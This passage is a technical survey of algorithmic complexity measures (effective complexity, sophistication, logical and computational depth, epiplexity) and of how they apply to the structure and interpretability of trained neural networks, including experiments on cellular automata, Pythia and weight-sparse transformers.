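Effective complexity uses a two-part description in which the model is a probability distribution. Gell-Mann and Lloyd call the distribution an ensemble, E, and define its total information as

Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E),

where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities, and H(E) is the distribution's entropy. The effective complexity of an object is K(E) for the best distribution.

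*Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) explains the sum K(E) + H(E) by imagining a scientist who has one piece of data and wants a theory of the process that produced it. The theory should be simple, so K(E) should be small, and it should rule out many possibilities, so H(E) should be small too. A uniform distribution over a billion possible theories of physics, for example, is easy to state but explains very little.

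Physicists already had an equivalent quantity. Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, studied it in connection with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches and sorts the molecules of a gas and seems to lower the gas's entropy without doing work. Each measurement reduces the demon's uncertainty about the gas but lengthens the demon's record by about as many bits, so on average the sum of the two does not fall.

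### A rainfall record

Suppose a weather station records whether it rained on each of 10,000 days. Half of each year is a wet season, when it rains on 90 percent of days, and the other half is a dry season, when it rains on 10 percent. Exactly 1,000 days are exceptions, either dry days in the wet season or rainy days in the dry season, and they follow no further pattern. Assume that it takes 14 bits to state the length of the record, and 40 bits to state the length and the seasons together. The figures leave out short fixed instructions.

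| Distribution | K(E) | H(E) | Total information | −log₂ of this record's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on any day has a 50 percent chance | 14 | 10,000 | 10,014 | 10,000 |
| Seasonal, with chances of 90 and 10 percent | 40 | 4,690 | 4,730 | 4,690 |
| Seasonal, with chances of 99 and 1 percent | 40 | 808 | 848 | 6,774 |
| This record is certain | 4,730 | 0 | 4,730 | 0 |

The shortest program for the record has about 4,730 bits. The first distribution is a poor theory because it ignores the seasons, and its total information is 5,284 bits higher than necessary. The distribution with chances of 99 and 1 percent has by far the lowest total, but it is also a poor theory because it predicts about 100 exceptions to the seasonal pattern, and the record has 1,000. Under this theory, a typical outcome has a probability of about 2^(−808), while the actual record has a probability of 2^(−6,774).

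The other two distributions are both acceptable. The simpler one is the seasonal theory with chances of 90 and 10 percent, so the effective complexity of the record is 40 bits.

Ay and colleagues turn the two tests in this example into a definition with two tolerance parameters, δ and Δ. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among all distributions E that satisfy

E(x) ≥ 2^(−(1+δ)·H(E)) and Σ(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ.

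The first condition requires x to be typical of E, and δ controls how much less likely than a typical outcome x may be. The theory that predicts 100 exceptions would pass only if δ were above 7, but δ is normally a small fraction. The second condition uses Δ as a significance level. If Δ were above 5,284, the theory that ignores the seasons would also pass, and the effective complexity would fall to 14 bits.

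Antunes and colleagues point out that the original proposal didn't discuss how precisely the conditions should hold, and that it suggested limiting the time a program may take to compute the distribution. Ay and colleagues drop the time limit but require the program for E to compute E's entropy too. This requirement excludes some distributions. In an appendix they construct one whose probabilities a program can compute to any accuracy, but whose entropy is 2 + Ω, where Ω is Chaitin's uncomputable halting probability.

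### Simple strings and complex ones

Ay and colleagues prove that incompressible strings have very low effective complexity, as Gell-Mann and Lloyd intended. The same model that shows a record of coin flips has tiny sophistication can be used to show this. Treated as a distribution, it makes all n-bit strings equally likely, and its total information is about n + log₂ n. An incompressible string has about the same complexity under the prefix version of K, in which a program has to mark its own end, so the distribution passes both tests. The string's effective complexity is therefore at most log₂ n plus smaller terms.

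They also prove that some strings are about as complex as they could be. For every length n there is a string whose effective complexity is at least

(1 − δ)n − (1 + 2δ) log₂ n,

minus smaller terms. For a million bits and a δ of 0.01, that is about 990,000 bits.

The proof first replaces the distribution E with a set S, which contains every string whose probability is at least 2^(−(1+δ)·H(E)). Probabilities add up to 1, so S has at most 2^((1+δ)·H(E)) members. The string x is in S, and describing S takes only slightly more bits than describing E. Since the total information of E is close to K(x), picking x out of S must take nearly log₂ |S| bits. If it took far fewer, a program that described S and then picked out x would be shorter than the shortest program for x.

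The strings Kolmogorov asked about, which have no good model simpler than themselves, violate this condition for every simple set. So no distribution much simpler than such a string can pass the tests. These strings are rare, because the result about incompressible strings covers all but a tiny fraction of strings. They are also extremely deep.

Their existence contradicts a remark by Gell-Mann and Lloyd, who wrote of their measure: "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" In *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*, Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2010) look for a true version of the remark. They consider stationary processes, whose statistics don't change over time, and let the tolerance Δ be any fixed fraction of the string's length n. Almost every sufficiently long output then has an effective complexity of only about log₂ n bits, even if no program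 can compute the process's probabilities.

The proof uses the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, the basis of zip files. On long outputs, this algorithm compresses almost as well as the entropy of the process allows. The model can therefore be "all n-bit strings that Lempel-Ziv compresses to less than a certain size", with that limit set slightly above what the process needs. Specifying this model takes a general compression program and two numbers, n and the size limit, and none of the rules of the process.

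With a tolerance of one percent, a model of a trillion-bit string can omit rules that would shorten the description by nearly 10 billion bits and still stay within the tolerance. A low effective complexity for a large network's weights, measured with a tolerance this generous, would therefore not show that the network had few rules. Ay and colleagues conclude that effective complexity needs further conditions, such as constraints, to reflect the complexity of the process that produced a string.

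### Deciding what counts as a regularity

A constraint limits which distributions are acceptable as theories. Ay and colleagues give the example of a scientist whose data are the present state of the universe. The fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, is about 1/137. If the scientist considers this value important, only theories that predict a value close to it are acceptable. Another scientist who regards the value as an accident can accept simpler theories, and so tends to find a lower effective complexity for the same universe. Constraints can also express prior knowledge, such as the temperature of a gas whose molecules someone has measured.

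Suppose the rainfall record shows 30 straight days of rain during one wet season. The seasonal theory implies that such spells happen now and then, so this one is incidental. But a hydrologist studying the flood that followed may accept only theories under which it rains on each of those days. Adding the dates to the theory takes about 19 bits and lowers the entropy by 14. Effective complexity rises from 40 to 59 bits, while total information rises by only 5.

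A historian might want a theory that specifies the weather on every day. The only acceptable distribution is then the one that gives this record probability 1, so the effective complexity is 4,730 bits. That is 80 times the hydrologist's figure, although both use the same data and the same significance level (say, 50 bits).

One of Ay and colleagues' lemmas implies that a requirement that takes b bits to state raises the effective complexity by at most about b bits, if Δ may also rise by about b bits. For this bound to apply, the object must meet the requirement, a program must be able to check whether any given string meets it, and any mixture of acceptable distributions must also be acceptable. The hydrologist's requirement meets these conditions. Giving the dates takes about 19 bits, and the requirement adds 19 bits to the effective complexity.

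The historian's requirement takes one line to state but adds 4,690 bits. It fails the condition about mixtures, because mixing two theories that each determine every day's weather gives a theory that leaves some days undetermined. When a theory must answer a question about the record, as here, the limit is roughly the length of the question plus the length of the answer.

Constraints can only raise effective complexity, since they shrink the set of acceptable theories. To remove a regularity they consider unimportant, someone has to raise the tolerance or start from less detailed data instead. For example, a reservoir manager who needs only the number of wet days each year could replace the daily record with 27 annual totals, which don't show the seasons.

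### McAllister's objection

In 2003 the philosopher James McAllister argued that effective complexity is not a suitable measure of an object's information content. An object has many regularities, and no unique set of them is the relevant one, so it has no unique effective complexity. McAllister concluded that Kolmogorov complexity is a better measure of information.

The rainfall record supports the premise, since nothing in the 10,000 bits determines whether the hydrologist or the historian is right about what matters. The measure is still usable because investigators can state their constraints, and the value is fixed once the data, the constraints, both tolerances and the machine are specified. The value then describes the object together with the aims of the investigation. Similarly, a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the seats and another relative to the track,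 and either figure is useful if the speaker says which it is.

The reply doesn't make effective complexity a property of the object alone, so McAllister's objection holds whenever someone quotes a figure for it without the constraints. The objection is less damaging as a comparison with Kolmogorov complexity, because at a low significance level the total information stays close to K(x) whatever the constraints are, as it does in all the acceptable descriptions of the rainfall record. People with different aims therefore nearly agree on the total and disagree only about how much of it is structure.

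### An auditor and a physicist

Much the same happens when people with different aims study one trained network. A physicist may want to know how training shapes networks in general. For that purpose, the network is a typical draw from the distribution of networks that the same training procedure could produce from different random starting weights, and anything that depends on its particular starting weights is incidental.

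Suppose an unlucky start gave this network a harmful behavior that only a few runs of the procedure produce. The physicist treats the behavior as noise, but a safety auditor has to account for it, so the auditor has more structure to describe in the same weights. As with the bank's one exception, the extra structure may be tiny compared with the whole description but extremely hard to find.

Another auditor may have far less structure to describe than the physicist. If the only question is whether any of a million test prompts makes the network reveal a password, the auditor can ignore the weights and record a yes or no for each prompt. If every answer is no, the record is a million zeros and has an effective complexity of about 20 bits. The physicist's distribution may take billions of bits to describe, because it has to include the regularities of the training data. A guarantee about other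 prompts would require the auditor to study a different object, such as the network's behaviour on every possible input.

A claim that a model has too much structure for people to understand is therefore incomplete unless it states a purpose. The purpose determines what is being described (the weights, all of the model's answers, or one kind of behaviour), which features a theory must explain, and how much error or extra length is tolerable. Claims that a model is interpretable should include the same information, because a developer could make almost any model look simple by choosing a narrow enough question or a loose enough tolerance.

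Naming a purpose still doesn't give us a value for effective complexity, because the measure is defined in terms of K, which no program can compute. Ay and colleagues wrote in 2008 that they did not yet know how useful the measure would be for studying natural systems.

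## Why three of the measures nearly coincide and are rarely high

Sophistication and effective complexity are lengths in bits, while logical depth is a running time, so comparing them requires a common unit. Researchers use the Busy Beaver function to convert between them:

BB(n) = the longest running time of any program of up to n bits that eventually stops.

BB(n) grows faster than any function a program can compute. If a short program computes t(n), a slightly longer one can count to t(n) before stopping, and it needs only about log₂ n bits to store n. For example, if t(n) is a tower of exponents, 2^(2^(2^…)), with n twos, then for n equal to a million, a program of 20 bits plus a constant runs for more than t(n) steps. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because knowing BB(n) would let us solve the halting problem for programs of up to n bits by running each for BB(n) steps.

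Antunes and colleagues use the function in reverse to convert a running time of N steps into the length of the shortest program that runs for at least N steps and then stops. Applying this to logical depth gives a rescaled depth, measured in bits. All practical running times are tiny on this scale. A training run of 10^27 steps comes to a few hundred bits at most, because a program of that size can count to 10^27.

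### Sophistication and rescaled depth

Antunes and colleagues prove that the two measures agree up to logarithmic terms. For some constant e, every significance level c and every sufficiently long string x,

rescaled depth of x at level c + e log|x| ≤ soph_c(x) + e log|x|,

sophistication of x at level c + e log|x| ≤ rescaled depth_c(x) + e log|x|.

To prove the first inequality, let p be the smallest good model and d the data from which it produces x. By definition p stops on all data, so we can let t be the most steps it takes on any data of the same length as d. A program can compute t from p and the length of d, so a program only slightly longer than p can run for at least t steps. The two-part description of x, consisting of p and d, is a nearly shortest program for x and finishes within about t steps. The rescaled depth of x is therefore at most the length of p plus a logarithmic term.

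Proving the second inequality requires turning a fast program into a small model. Suppose a program of k bits prints x in at most BB(l) steps, where l is at most k.

1. Run all programs of k bits and all programs of l bits in parallel.
2. List the outputs of the k-bit programs in order of running time.
3. Whenever an l-bit program stops, put a marker in the list.

The string x comes before the last marker, because the program that prints it is no slower than the slowest l-bit program. There are at most 2^l markers, so l bits are enough to identify the segment of the list that contains x. That segment is the model, and the position of x within it is the data. Giving the position in a segment of 2^j strings takes j bits. At most 2^(k−j) segments can be that large, so identifying one of them takes only k − j bits. The whole description therefore has about k bits, the same as the original program.

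The logarithmic terms are small compared with the length of a large file. For a string of a trillion bits, log₂|x| is about 40. But these terms shift the significance level as well as the value, and sophistication can drop sharply when the level rises by a few bits. The two curves therefore lie close together, but their values at a given level may be far apart. Antunes and colleagues show that such gaps can occur even at levels that don't depend on the string's length, since some strings have a rescaled depth close to their full length and a sophistication below a fixed limit.

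The measures differ partly because splitting a description into two parts conveys extra information. A k-bit string can be divided into a model and data at k + 1 places, so the place of the division can carry up to about log₂ k bits that the total length doesn't count. Programs that mark their own end avoid this problem, but the measures still don't agree to within a constant.

### Effective complexity and extreme depth

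Ay and colleagues showed that effective complexity is close to the version of sophistication that uses finite sets as models, so Antunes and colleagues conclude that effective complexity is also close to rescaled depth.

The match holds for effective complexity without constraints, when the tolerance δ for untypical strings is a small number of bits. If δ is a fixed fraction such as one percent, the matching significance levels can differ by about one percent of K(x). Constraints can break the match entirely. For example, the historian who wanted a theory of every day's weather gave the rainfall record an effective complexity of 4,730 bits, but a short, fast program turns 4,730 bits into the record, and the record's rescaled depth is tiny.

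Ay and colleagues also found a sharp threshold. Let f be any increasing function that a program can compute. If the effective complexity of x is greater than

K(C(x)) + K(c) + K(f) + a constant,

then the logical depth of x at significance level c is greater than f(C(x)). The tolerance Δ in the effective complexity must be slightly larger than c, and x must meet a technical condition that most strings meet. The main term, K(C(x)), is the number of bits needed to state how complex x is. For a string of a trillion bits, this is at most around 50 bits. The function f can be the tower of exponents, which has a very short description. So a string whose effective complexity is even slightly above the threshold takes an absurdly long time to compute from any nearly shortest program.

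The proof starts from a string x that some nearly shortest program prints within the time limit. Equally short programs print a set of strings within that limit, and a short program can list the whole set because it can stop each candidate program at the limit. The string x is a typical member, and picking it out takes about C(x) bits. The uniform distribution on the set is therefore an acceptable theory of x, and stating it requires little more than the value of C(x) and the time limit. Incompressible strings fall just below the threshold, and nearly all of them are shallow. Ay and colleagues compare the jump in depth to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

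With unlimited computing time, the four measures reduce to two. One is Kolmogorov complexity (K). The other is a curve that shows how much structure a string has at each significance level. Sophistication, rescaled depth and unconstrained effective complexity are three ways to express this curve. Strings with the same length and the same K can have very different curves, so the curve is a separate property from K. *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2015) reports that every decreasing curve with a short description matches the curve of some string, to within small errors.

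### When the reader already has some information

Someone who interprets a network already has its weights, so interpretability depends on how hard it is to compute an explanation from them. Bédard studied sophistication and rescaled depth in this relative form, where programs can read an extra string that doesn't count toward their length, and found that the two measures then need not be close.

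Bédard's example uses a very unusual kind of string. Suppose it has a million bits and a complexity of 800,000, and no model simpler than 800,000 bits gives a description noticeably shorter than the string. Alexey Milovanov proved that any 800,000 bits of such a string are enough to reconstruct the rest, with a little extra information. Each half of the string is incompressible and looks like a record of coin flips, so on its own it is shallow and has low sophistication. But a program of about 300,000 bits can compute the second half from the first. Relative to the first half, the second has a sophistication of about 300,000 bits and a rescaled depth of about 800,000.

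Without help, a program of 300,000 bits either stops within BB(300,000) steps or never stops. This one can run for about BB(800,000) steps because the first half supplies halting information. Bédard shows that the gap between the measures depends on how much halting information the extra string contains and how easily a program can use it. For instance, bits 501 to 2,000 of Chaitin's halting probability Ω are useless for solving the halting problem without the first 500. If the extra string has no halting information, the gap shrinks to a logarithmic term.

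Bédard also derives a rule for pairs of strings: the rescaled depth of x and y together is about the larger of the depth of x alone and the depth of y given x. The rule holds at the lowest significance level, for strings whose curves end in a clear drop. In the example, the pair is extremely deep even though each half is shallow on its own. Rating the parts of a network one at a time could in principle miss depth in the same way, but only if the parts contained a great deal of halting information.

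### Why high values require halting information

Suppose x has a rescaled depth of s bits, so that no halting program shorter than s bits runs as long as the fastest nearly shortest program for x. Someone who has x and knows the length of such a program can run all programs of that length in parallel until one prints x. By then, every program shorter than s bits that ever halts has done so. So x, with only a logarithmic amount of extra information, is enough to solve the halting problem for all programs shorter than s bits. By the closeness theorem, the same is true of a string with a sophistication of s bits, up to logarithmic terms.

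*Derandomization under Different Resource Constraints* (2022) proves this link differently. The proof runs all programs in parallel, measures each program's running time by how many digits of Ω have become final when that program stops, and then groups programs that stop at the same stage.

*Algorithmic statistics* uses two old, scratched recordings to illustrate how little a model made of halting information reveals about its string. If the smallest good models of the two recordings are large and equally complex, they may contain almost exactly the same information, namely the number of short programs that halt. In that case, neither model would separate the original music from the scratches, as one might hope a good model would.

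### The odds of producing a sophisticated string

A random process almost never produces a string with a lot of halting information. Vereshchagin and Shen give a precise statement for a close relative of sophistication that differs from it only by logarithmic terms. Let M be a program that can flip coins, and let C(M) be its complexity. For some constant c and all n and d, the probability that M outputs a string of at most n bits whose sophistication at level c log n exceeds

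d + C(M) + c log n

is at most 2^(−d). Apart from the logarithmic terms, a program of 10,000 bits thus has less than one chance in 2^100 of printing a string with a sophistication above 10,100 bits. The theorem also covers programs that sometimes run forever.

This is because coin flips are unlikely to share much information with any string fixed in advance. Let u be such a string, and consider all outputs x that are at least d bits easier to describe for someone who knows u. A short random program prints x with a probability of at most about 2^(−K(x)). Knowing u raises this limit by a factor of at least 2^d for each x. The raised limits still add up to at most 1, so the original ones add up to at most 2^(−d). The result for sophisticated strings follows when u is a string of halting information.

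The limit can't be much lower. A program can generate s random bits, which have probability 2^(−s) of being the correct s bits of halting information. If they are, the program can use them to build a string with a sophistication of about s.

### What this means for trained networks

A trained network is the output of a program that runs on data and uses random numbers for the starting weights. If we treated the training data as part of the program M, C(M) would include the complexity of the data. For a large language model, that could be trillions of bits, which would make the theorem's limit useless.

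A more helpful theorem from Vereshchagin and Shen applies to any program that stops on every input. The sophistication of its output is at most about the sophistication of its input plus the complexity of the program, though the significance level may rise by a similar amount. Training for a preset number of steps always stops, so the theorem applies. If the training program and all its libraries compress to 10 million bits, the weights can exceed the data and random numbers in sophistication by only about 10 million bits, even if the weights take up trillions of bits.

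So if the data have low sophistication, the weights almost certainly do too. The condition on the data is an assumption about the world, and it very likely holds if a fairly short program with access to coin flips could simulate the physical processes that produced the data, including the people who wrote the text. Mathematical writing doesn't obviously violate it. A library may contain statements that thousands of particular programs never halt, but a short program can derive them all if they follow from a few axioms. A dataset would violate the assumption if it contained a billion-bit string with no good model simpler than the string itself. Such strings exist, but they carry a great deal of halting information, and nobody knows how to obtain one.

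Leonid Levin doubts that strings with much halting information exist in nature. Bédard disagrees, arguing that a universe with simple laws produces halting information by continuing to run, since larger numbers solve the halting problem for longer programs. But the amount would be very small. A program of a few hundred bits can count far beyond the number of steps any physical clock has made so far, so the clock's reading can't settle the halting problem for programs longer than that. Bédard also suggests that some apparent noise may consist of pieces like the two halves above. No test could rule this out, because each piece looks perfectly random.

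Developers choose the network that performs best rather than a random one, but choosing among 1,000 training runs multiplies the chance of an unusual result by at most 1,000, which adds about 10 bits to the limit. So if the assumption about data holds, a real model's sophistication is extremely unlikely to be close to the size of its weights. An argument that a more capable model must be harder to understand therefore can't be based on high values of sophistication, rescaled depth or unconstrained effective complexity. Low values don't show that a model is easy to understand either, because physics textbooks and records of coin flips both have them.

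### Rating the text of Legg's smallest predictor

The smallest predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n consists of a few instructions and the number h. For n equal to a million, h takes about 1,000,041 bits in the form Legg uses. Legg's lower limit implies that no program much shorter than a million bits can print the predictor's text, since a few more instructions to run the text would make that program a predictor too. The text can therefore be compressed by at most about 41 bits plus a constant.

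At any significance level above that small surplus, the text gets the same ratings as a record of a million coin flips. Its Kolmogorov complexity is about a million bits, it has almost no depth, and its sophistication and effective complexity are each around 20 bits.

But the text is full of halting information, because h is the number of programs that write forever. Every string with high sophistication contains such information, and some strings with low sophistication do too. The rarity argument applies in both cases. Without halting information in its data, a training process has almost no chance of finding the correct h for a large n.

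### Text or behaviour

The predictor's behaviour is very different from its text, because no program, however long, can make the same guesses quickly. To show this, we choose any computable time limit f(k) and list all programs so that each one appears infinitely often. We then build a sequence one symbol at a time. For symbol k, we give the k-th program on the list the symbols so far and f(k) steps to guess the next one. We write the opposite of its guess, or 0 if it doesn't answer in time.

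Every predictor that always answers within the time limit is wrong on this sequence infinitely often. But the sequence is only slightly more complex than f, so if f has a description somewhat shorter than n bits, as the tower of exponents does, Legg's predictor learns the sequence. Legg's predictor must therefore sometimes take longer than f allows, and so must any other program that makes the same guesses. The behaviour as a whole is irreducibly slow, although a record of the guesses on a million particular inputs takes up a million bits and is quick to copy.

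The text can be shallow while the behaviour is slow because a predictor of this kind may wait forever if it has the wrong number in place of h. Similarly, Vereshchagin and Shen point out that the shortest program for a highly sophisticated string is incompressible, so it has low sophistication itself.

This can't happen with an ordinary neural network, because computing its output takes a fixed number of operations whatever the weights are. A record of its answers therefore can't be much more sophisticated than the weights and prompts together, so if both have low sophistication, the behaviour does too.

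The Kolmogorov complexity of a network's weights can still be much higher than that of its behaviour. In a layer of 4,096 units, reordering the units along with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged apart from rounding. There are 4,096! possible orders, so the choice of order alone can add about 43,000 bits to the complexity of the weights. Unused weights can add far more.

Legg defines a predictor's complexity as the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses, so it depends only on the predictor's behaviour. Someone who asks what a network will do is also asking about behaviour, and the order of the units is irrelevant. But an interpretability researcher who searches the weights for a particular mechanism has to work with them as written, including the arbitrary order of the units. A complexity limit on the behaviour applies to the written weights, or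 vice versa, only with a further argument, such as the one from operations that always finish.

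## Versions with limited computing time, and measurements on trained networks

Sophistication and its relatives are rarely high, partly because they set no limit on how long a program may run. With unlimited time, a short program can replace billions of bits of learned rules, as exhaustive search does in chess. Such programs take too long to be of use to real networks or the people who study them. Some researchers have therefore defined structure relative to a time limit, and others have measured trained networks directly.

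### What a time limit changes

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random key into a long string that no fast test can reliably tell from coin flips. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. The generator in the earlier example turns a 256-bit key into a million bits. A program with unlimited time can try all 2^256 keys, find the one that matches the first few thousand bits, and predict the rest perfectly. Under a realistic time limit, no program can do noticeably better than guessing, so the string is noise to any program with that limit.

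*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) proves a version of this for trained models, treating them as programs that quickly compute a probability for any string. A model with unlimited time could encode each output of the generator in 256 bits, while a model that treats the outputs as coin flips needs a million bits. Yet any fast model that does at least as well as the coin-flip model must be almost identical to it. If a fast model gave the generator's outputs noticeably higher probabilities than it gave real coin flips, those probabilities would give a fast test for telling the two apart, which is impossible by definition.

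A time limit can also create structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. Its weights have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the rules, the training program and a random seed are enough to regenerate them. But a player without time to repeat the training or search every line of play needs megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

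### Time-limited sophistication and computational depth

Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The simplest time-limited version of sophistication is the length of the shortest model that halts on all data and describes x in at most K^t(x) + c bits, counting both the model and the data.

The clocked interpreter, which stops after t steps, makes this definition useless because it can serve as the model for any string x, with the shortest program that produces x within t steps as its data. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the time-limited sophistication of every string is below a single constant. They state this for every c, but their proof works only if c is at least the length of the interpreter.

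Computational depth doesn't require splitting a description into model and data. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006), in *Computational Depth*, introduce it as a measure of "nonrandom" or "useful" information. For a time limit t, its basic form is

K^t(x) − K(x),

the number of extra bits a program needs in order to be fast. Like logical depth, this is low for a million zeros, a record of coin flips and the generator's output.

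The results of a million difficult chess endgames may be much deeper. Storing them takes about 1.6 million bits, while the slow code that generates the tables takes perhaps 100,000. If a simple rule picks out the positions and no shorter fast program exists, the results' computational depth with a one-second time limit is about 1.5 million bits.

Logical depth is the running time needed to produce a string when the program may be longer than the shortest one by a fixed amount. Computational depth is the extra program length needed when the running time is fixed. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2008) derives a quantitative relation between the two. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) gives a counterpart to Bennett's slow growth law, showing that no efficient computation can increase a string's computational depth under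 standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

The computational depth of a record of a network's behaviour is the extra length an explanation needs to be quick to follow. Compressing the record can't measure this depth, because a compressed file gives only upper limits on K and, if it unpacks quickly, on K^t, and the difference between two upper limits doesn't limit the difference between the true values.

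### The definition of epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"). They start from a random source of data, X, instead of a single string. A model is a program P that can do two things within a time limit T: produce random samples and calculate the probability of any given string. They choose the program that minimises

|P| + the expected value of log₂ 1/P(X),

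which is the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The epiplexity of X is the length of the chosen program, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity thus measures the structure that a fast model can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

The requirement to calculate probabilities quickly rules out the clocked interpreter. It can produce samples quickly by running random programs, but the probability of a particular string is a sum over all the programs that print it, and there are far too many to run.

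For the pseudorandom generator with a random key, the time-bounded entropy is almost a million bits and the epiplexity is at most a small constant. This depends on treating the key as random. If X were one particular output with probability 1, the best model would contain the key, so the epiplexity would be 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code, and the entropy would be zero.

No theorem shows that ordinary data have high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), some sources of n-bit strings have an epiplexity of at least a fixed multiple of log n. But log₂ n is only about 40 for a trillion bits, so the evidence for large values comes from experiments.

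### Estimating epiplexity from training runs

No one can search through all fast programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. They estimate how many bits it takes to describe the training run that produced a network's weights. Counting the bits needed to store each weight can greatly overstate how much the network has learned, especially when a large network is trained on little data.

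The simpler method, prequential coding, uses the training loss, the number of bits needed to encode each new token (a word or part of a word) with the network at that point in training. The estimate is the total amount by which these losses exceed the final loss. For example, if a network trains on a billion tokens with an average loss of 3.2 bits and a final loss of 3.0 bits, the estimate is 200 million bits. The estimate is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

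The more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a "student" network on tokens sampled from a "teacher" network. Each step adds only about as many bits to the description as the difference between the teacher's predictions and the student's. This gives an explicit code from which a computer can rebuild the student in a known time. Finzi and colleagues find that requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler method, and that the simpler method's estimates are usually several times as large. The two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity.

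The length of the requential code is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the Kolmogorov complexity of the student's weights. It isn't an upper bound on the epiplexity of the data, because the best fast program could be longer than the student and predict better. The prequential estimate isn't a strict upper bound on either quantity.

Both estimates also miss structure that training cannot find. Fortnow considers a list of messages, each paired with its encryption under one fixed key. A short, fast program that contains the key describes the list very well, but a learner that found this program would have broken the cipher. The list's true epiplexity includes the key, while an estimate from training would count the encrypted text as noise.

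The estimates also count stored facts as structure. Suppose a network learns a telephone directory with a million entries from repeated questions. Its loss starts at 23 bits per number and ends near zero, so the prequential estimate is at least 23 million bits, even though the numbers follow no rules. A large estimate for a language model could come from rules, memorised facts, or both.

### Experiments on structure and computing power

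Finzi and colleagues first tested elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of two-state cells, and a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Networks had to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 updates.

- Under rule 15, the network quickly learned to predict perfectly, so epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were both low.
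- Under rule 30, it made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero.
- Under rule 54, it improved slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high.

There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. The length of the rule therefore can't explain why the results differ.

A model can also have to learn more than is in the program that generates its data. In another experiment, networks read a random table of transition probabilities for eight symbols and then predicted a sequence generated from it. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the table was complete or entirely missing. A network given only part of the table had to learn both to use it and to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence.

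More computing power can make the best model simpler. With rule 54, epiplexity at first rose with computing power, because networks that predicted the final row directly learned more about the patterns that move along the row and collide. Past a certain budget, a network that computed the intermediate rows one at a time did better. The best total description then became abruptly shorter and epiplexity fell, probably because this network had learned the simple rule itself. This is a small counterexample to the claim that better predictors must contain more structure. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon for natural data at practical budgets.

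In a comparison of three kinds of natural data (web text, chess games and small images) using 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random, such as the exact values of individual pixels. Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

They also used scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data, to derive estimates for larger runs. With typical values in these formulas, estimated epiplexity grows in proportion to T^0.19 while computing power is scarce, so a thousand times as much computation raises it by a factor of only about 3.7. For a fixed dataset, it eventually levels off. With ample computing power, ten times as much data raises that final level by a factor of about 5.

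These estimates support part of the pessimists' argument, because networks trained with more data and computation seem to store more learned information. But the estimates don't measure how that information is arranged. In a chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues, extra structure went along with more useful knowledge. Some networks were trained on game records that listed the moves before the final position, and others on records that gave the final position first. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups were equally good at chess puzzles, but the networks trained on the second order were much better at judging which side was ahead.

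### Compressing trained language models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) studies the size of trained networks using singular learning theory, which covers models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings give the same behaviour. The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, describes how quickly the region of good weight settings shrinks as the tolerated extra loss ε decreases. Apart from a slowly changing factor, the region's volume is proportional to ε^λ.

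Halving ε therefore divides the volume by about 2^λ, so it takes about λ more bits to specify a point inside the region. If every weight mattered independently, λ would be half the number of weights, but redundancy makes it smaller. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent the source of the data exactly, some two-part code for n data points is only about λ log n longer than an ideal code designed with knowledge of the source.

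They compared estimates of λ with actual compression in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Both rose during training, so the networks became less compressible.

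A loss increase of 0.5 nats (the usual unit) is large, because it means the network gives the correct next token about 40 percent less probability on a typical prediction. Urdshals and colleagues report similar results with other tolerances, but they caution that estimates of λ depend on the estimation method's settings and that nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer.

The compressed size is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the rounded network, which behaves somewhat differently from the original. It gives no estimate of logical depth, which depends on how long the shortest programs for the weights take to run.

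### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. This discourages a network from spreading one concept across many neurons.

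Gao and colleagues measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks they wrote, in which a model must choose between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest group of neurons and other internal units that could reach a target loss of 0.15 while all other units stayed fixed at their average values. Such a group is called a circuit, and its size is the number of connections in it. The geometric mean of circuit sizes across the tasks was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

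The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later part of the network copies this information to the end of the string.

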